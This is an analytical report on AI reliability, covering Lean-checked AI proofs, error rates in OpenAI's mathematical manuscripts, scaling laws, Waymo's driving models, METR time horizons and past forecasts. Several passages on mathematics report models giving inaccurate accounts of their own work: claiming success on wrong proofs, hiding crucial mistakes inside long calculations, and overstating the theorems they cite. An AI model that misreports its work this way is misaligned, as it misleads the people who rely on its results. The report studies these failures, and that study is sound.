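Outside review has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and one formally verified. Most of the results without a Lean proof have therefore yet to be independently confirmed.

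### What Lean leaves to people

Liu also reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it as a Lean file of reportedly about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. The file is too long for anyone to read, so people have to check the proof by running the kernel on the file and studying the much shorter part that states the theorem and defines its terms.

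Translating a statement into Lean needs care, because Lean can't check whether the formal version means what its author intended. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that people translated into Lean and reviewed. Language models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11. A public library of 3,604 formal conjectures has had 511 such corrections. Epoch took 50 of its 68 problems from a library of this kind and had AI translate the other 18, and warns that errors may remain. A model that proves a wrongly translated conjecture may have proved something trivial.

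Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Lean's kernel doesn't require a proof to be well organised either. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) found that 40 per cent of OpenAI's formal proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 per cent of those in Mathlib.

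### Whether the checker vindicates the critics

Both sides claim these successes. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus recommend joining networks to explicit rules where people need to trust the result. AlphaProof fits that description, because exact rules determine which of its network's guesses are accepted. Google DeepMind itself calls AlphaGeometry 2 a "neuro-symbolic hybrid system", and the symbolic part of that system also derives conclusions.

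Proponents of scaling can point to results that models obtained without formal tools. The 2025 gold-medal proofs were in ordinary language, and so was the disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that, for the ten August results, the model found each argument before formalising it in Lean, which then certified it. The companies may have used automatic checkers in training, though, so these results don't show that networks could have reached this level without such checkers.

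Even in AlphaProof, the Lean kernel rejects bad steps but does not generate any steps itself. Sutton could fairly describe the system as learning and search, the two methods he expects to work best. But it also depends on definitions and theorems that people wrote in Lean by hand, and a developer quoted in Scientific American says many areas of mathematics still lack these building blocks.

After 2025, it is very hard to maintain that neural networks cannot find long valid arguments without symbolic help. There is a much stronger case that people shouldn't trust such an argument until something else has checked it. OpenAI follows this principle by publishing Lean proofs, and it warns that results without one may contain errors.

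Another network can do some of the checking. Liu and his colleagues have built systems in which one language model writes a proof or a criticism and another reviews it, all in English. In one case, three leading AI systems reviewed a number theory paper for twelve rounds and found no error, but the team's OSVerify then found one. The system's builders chose this case study. A report of no errors from OSVerify is also weaker evidence than acceptance by Lean, because nobody knows how many errors OSVerify misses.

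### Hard problems solved and answers wrong

A mathematician needs only one correct proof. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. The proof checker Lean accepts the few correct proofs and rejects the other 196 or so. Someone who asks the same model once, without a checker, gets a wrong proof 98 per cent of the time, and has no warning if the model always claims success.

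When Epoch ran extra attempts, Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 on the five problems it solved, and in none of 172 on the others. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, but proved two others in only one of three attempts each. Overall, 7 per cent of attempts succeeded. The failures wasted much of the $220,000 spent on computation, but none led anyone to believe a false theorem.

OpenAI's October release is harder to interpret because the company chose what to publish. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Even if each of the 722 manuscripts solved a different problem, the model's success rate would be 18 per cent. It matters a great deal whether the model reported failure on the remaining problems or wrote convincing false proofs. Sutherland wants OpenAI to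 publish the failures too.

First Proof gives a better idea of the error rate, because OpenAI ran its model on all ten problems (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Experts judged about half the solutions correct. With only ten problems, the 95 per cent interval for the model's error rate runs from 19 to 81 per cent. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that all the models together had solved perhaps eight of the ten. "But they also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage," he told Scientific American in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. He complained that the models hide a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation, or overstate a published theorem they cite.

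The withdrawals in October amount to 0.4 per cent of the manuscripts. This is a minimum for the share with errors, since it counts only errors that were found within a day and that OpenAI could not repair. OSVerify, using GPT-6 Astra, found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Liu lists as checked. If those 11 were a random sample, at least 76 per cent of the manuscripts would contain a mistake, with 95 per cent confidence (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

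A proof can contain a mistake that is easy to repair, so this doesn't mean that 76 per cent of the results are false. Papers by people contain mistakes too: the audit of 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* found seven whose published statements were false as written because they left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. To compare the two fairly, someone would have to run OSVerify on similar preprints by people and count only the errors that change a conclusion. Until then, the figures justify checking any unverified proof before relying on it, but they don't give a dependable error rate for the newest models.

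### Why driving and medicine have no equivalent of Lean

Once someone has correctly translated a mathematical problem into a formal language, the formal statement contains everything that determines whether a proof is right. A patient's notes do not determine a diagnosis, because they may be wrong or incomplete, and patients with identical notes can have different diseases. A program can check that a dose is below the limit for the recorded weight, but not that the scales were accurate or that the patient has the disease the drug treats. Nor can a program certify that a lane is free of pedestrians, because there is no exact definition of what counts as a pedestrian in camera images.

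Failed attempts also do more harm in driving and medicine than in mathematics. Astra could fail 178 times out of 192 and waste only money, and if Lean rejects every proof, the problem stays open. A self-driving car has a fraction of a second to act and can't take an action back. If it rejects every plan, it is still moving, and stopping on a freeway may be dangerous. A doctor who waits for certainty may treat the patient too late.

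Cars and clinics therefore rely on people or other neural networks as checkers, which also make mistakes. The remote worker who mistakenly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals was one such checker. Checking can also take as much work as the task itself, since a radiologist has to read a mammogram to confirm that it is clear.

The method works better for parts of these systems that engineers can specify exactly. A proof assistant could verify the braking calculation in the runtime monitor described earlier, but not the distance measurement that the calculation depends on.

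## Whether larger models and more data make systems reliable

Outside mathematics, no program can check most of a network's output, so the network has to fail very rarely. Proponents of scaling expect larger models and more data to make failures that rare. Their claim is partly testable, because researchers have measured how average error falls as developers add computation, and how often successive models complete tasks of a given length.

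### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is low when a model gives the actual next token a high probability. The loss followed a power law:

loss = a × C^(−α)

Here C is the computation used in training, and a and α are constants. The law held over about seven orders of magnitude, with α at roughly 0.05. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been training models too large for their data, and that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Their formula also included a constant that scaling never removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

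If an error rate follows such a law, cutting it to a tenth takes 10^(1/α) times the computation:

| Exponent α | Computation needed | Time, if computation grows tenfold every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 4 years |
| 0.3 | About 2,200 times | 7 years |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 20 years |
| 0.05 | 10²⁰ times | 40 years |

The last row is not a forecast for language models, because Kaplan's exponent describes loss, and the number of wrong answers can fall much faster than loss. If a model always picks the more probable of two answers, raising the right answer's probability from 49 to 51 per cent lowers the loss only from 0.71 to 0.67 but turns a wrong answer into a right one.

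Rare failures can also persist while the average loss falls. Suppose one driving situation in 100,000 involves a stopped school bus, and a network's loss is 6.0 in those situations and 2.0 in all others. These situations raise the average by only 0.00004. If a developer cuts the loss in ordinary situations by 10 per cent, the average drops to about 1.8, even if the network has become worse around buses. Developers can correct for this by collecting more examples of buses or giving them extra weight, but they have to know that the network handles buses poorly.

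### Waymo's study of prediction and planning

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) tested whether driving also follows a scaling law. They trained transformers to predict from five seconds of traffic how eight road users, such as the car itself and nearby pedestrians, would move over the next 11 seconds. The training data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's safety drivers.

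The loss again fell with computation according to a power law. The best use of ten times the computation was to make the model about 4.3 times as large and the dataset about 2.6 times as large. For the same amount of training computation, the best language model would be about 50 times larger than the best driving model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need more data to capture less common behaviour. A small model is also convenient because the model has to run inside a car.

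A model can predict recorded paths well and still drive badly, because each small error changes the situation it faces next. The researchers therefore also had their models drive in a simulator, where results improved with scale too. This is good evidence for the view that larger models and more data make systems reliable, because the simulator tests driving rather than just prediction.

However, the models received a tidy description of each scene, with the positions of road users, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights. The study therefore doesn't show whether scaling helps a network recognise an overturned trailer. The data probably also contained few serious crashes. Waymo's own benchmark implies that human drivers would have about one crash with a serious injury in 5.6 million miles. The data may contain more than that, because it could include other road users' crashes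 and the researchers selected for interesting scenes.

Better average prediction doesn't rule out new faults either. Waymo's school-bus defect came from a change to its prediction software.

### How long a task a model can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It tests agents, which are language models that can use tools and act on a computer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first do the tasks, which are mostly in software, to establish how long each takes. METR then runs each agent about six times per task and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and the agent usually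 works several times faster than a person.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 per cent. Its horizon at 80 per cent was about three hours, though Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives four.

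At the seven-month rate, the 80 per cent horizon would have grown from 15 minutes to only 54 in that time. So models improved faster than the trend even at the stricter standard, which supports the scaling side. But METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are mostly shorter. The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The 80 per cent horizon is probably more dependable, since it falls in a range where METR has more tasks.

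Equal percentage increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI models, they produced none that METR's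 staff considered useful.

A 50 per cent success rate is far too low for many purposes. Marcus writes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that "a graph that demands only 50% success does not address reliable performance." Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that even the 80 per cent figures come from unrealistic tasks. METR acknowledges that very few of its tasks penalise a single mistake. A single mistake can be fatal in driving, so METR's time horizon can't be applied to driving.

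Success rates on real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks unaided. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Naam calculates from company data that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

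The gap with METR's figures partly reflects different ways of measuring time. METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's own researchers already know the code and would finish sooner. Naam accepts that this could explain up to a tenfold gap, but the one he finds is larger. His OpenAI figure also includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

### From 50 per cent to 99 per cent

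METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. If one task in a hundred rejects every correct solution, no model can score above 99 per cent.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a way to calculate the missing figure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. If h is its 50 per cent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

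S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length squares the chance of success, as in the pⁿ formula for puzzles. To find the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p, set S(t) = p and take logarithms:

t = h × ln p / ln 0.5

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.32h, and for p = 0.99 it gives 0.0145h. The model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR measured 15 minutes. For Mythos Preview it predicts at least 5.2 hours, but the measured figure is three or four hours. Real agents are thus somewhat less reliable on short tasks than the model predicts.

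Ord withdrew the model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull. For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, the three curves give these results:

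| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| Log-logistic, with the 80% horizon set to a quarter of the 50% one | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |

The estimates differ by a factor of about two at 80 per cent and 17 at 99 per cent. Ord concludes that 99 per cent horizons are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work depends on them.

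A value of k below 1 doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of failing per hour on half of all tasks and a 90 per cent chance on the other half. It will complete 50 per cent of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 25 per cent of two-hour tasks, but it will actually complete (0.9² + 0.1²)/2, or 41 per cent. The failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

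*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length can't distinguish between these explanations, and proposes using repeated runs of the same task instead. In METR's older data, this method suggests that the failure rate of five leading models does not fall as a task goes on and may rise. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. The method also relies on several assumptions that the data can't confirm.

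When agents attempt the same tasks repeatedly, their failures tend to be concentrated in particular tasks. Zhao cites a finding that in 83 per cent of cases, an agent's runs of a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could rely on it for those, even though its overall success rate was near 50 per cent.

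### Reliability measured apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tried to measure this kind of difference directly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they tested 15 models on two benchmarks and scored them on consistency, robustness and predictability.

One part of consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If it succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the score for that task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an equally accurate agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on every task scores 0.36. The other parts of consistency are whether the agent takes similar steps each time and uses similar amounts of time and money.

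Robustness is the share of an agent's normal accuracy that remains when the researchers reword an instruction, make a tool fail or rearrange the data the agent receives. Predictability measures how closely the agent's stated confidence in each answer matches the outcome. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. They score safety separately, by how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results, because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

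This is some of the best evidence for the critics, but a high score on these measures doesn't mean that a system is right. Marcus's copying network would get full marks for consistent results, since it failed on every odd number every time. The overall score also penalises an agent for reaching correct answers by different routes, which many users wouldn't mind. But an agent with near-perfect accuracy must also have consistent results. If it succeeded 99 per cent of the time on every task, it would score at least 0.96 on that measure.

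### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer vision work for about five years, described reliability in terms of "nines" in an October 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and so on. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said, as quoted by a commenter in ctoth's Hacker News thread, *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. He thought that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his time there, which works out at 20 to 30 months for each. This estimate relies on his rough recollection and lacks a definition of failure.

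Scaling laws lead to much the same rule. If errors fall as a power of computation, and computation grows by the same factor every year, each nine takes the same length of time. In Ord's original model, every doubling of the horizon roughly halves the failure rate on a short task, so a nine takes 3.3 doublings. That is 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 13 months if it doubles every four. With the Weibull curve and k = 0.6, a nine takes 5.5 doublings, which is 39 months at the seven-month rate and 22 months at the four-month rate.

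The two camps can therefore agree that reliability improves steadily but disagree about whether a system will be ready in three years or twenty. OpenAI's figures suggest slow progress. On its two-to-four-hour tasks, failures fell from 77 to 54 per cent in seven months. If failures kept falling by the same proportion every seven months, agents would need almost three years to reach 90 per cent success and nearly four more to reach 99 per cent. But an extrapolation from two points is very rough, and the horizon has grown faster than its early trend suggested.

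Proponents of scaling see several ways to speed this up. One is reinforcement learning, which lets a model practise a rare situation as often as its developers like. According to Newsroom America, it has driven progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is unclear or slow to confirm. A driving simulator can give quick feedback, but only on situations that someone has thought to simulate. Waymo trained on synthetic scenarios, for example, but its cars still drove into freeway construction zones.

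Developers can also use more computation for each answer. Baniodeh and colleagues found that drawing many predictions from a small driving model and grouping similar ones made it competitive with a larger model, up to a point. But like voting, repeated attempts only help if a model is sometimes right. They would help little on the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed. A longer chain of thought may help more, because it can lead a model to a different method.

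The third answer is fleet data. Cars on the road encounter situations nobody thought to simulate, and the company can train the whole fleet on those situations. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles would come up about three times in Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles, which is enough to alert engineers but gives them very few examples to train on. A situation ten times as rare takes ten times as many miles to find. Fleet data can therefore add nines of reliability at a steady pace only while the fleet's mileage grows exponentially.

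### How forecasts turned out

Both camps have made forecasts specific enough to check:

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2019: Tesla will have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Wrong; its service began in 2025, with safety monitors |
| Musk, July 2025: Tesla's robotaxis will probably reach half the US population by the end of the year | Wrong |
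| Marcus, 2022: GPT-4 will still make things up and reason unreliably | Right |
| Marcus, 2022: other programs won't be able to rely on GPT-4's output | Right at first, but developers had solved much of the problem by 2024 |
| Marcus, 2022: in 2029, AI will still be unable to turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Not yet due, but looking doubtful |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026: the 50 per cent time horizon will be about 24 hours at the end of 2026 | Not yet due; at least 16 hours by May |

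Musk was right that Tesla would run robotaxis, but his dates were wrong by years. When he made his 2019 forecast, Tesla's cars could already handle most ordinary driving, but that was a poor guide to how much work remained, for the reason Karpathy gives. Waymo's record shows that driverless cars were possible, so Musk's missed dates are not evidence against deep learning in general.

Marcus's forecast about proofs was one of five tests he offered Musk as a bet in May 2022. The others included following the plot of a film and working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. AI systems have since formalised long research proofs in Lean. His forecast may still hold because it was about "arbitrary" proofs, and many of the results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean proof. He has done better at predicting that models will remain unreliable than at naming things they won't be able to do. But a forecast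 that a model will still make mistakes, with no estimate of how many, is nearly certain to come true.

Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, based her forecast on the trend and gave a 60 per cent chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. Within seven weeks, METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. Some forecasters instead overestimated progress. According to Naam, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had agents, by late 2026, completing software tasks that take people months, far beyond anything METR has measured or OpenAI reports from its own work.
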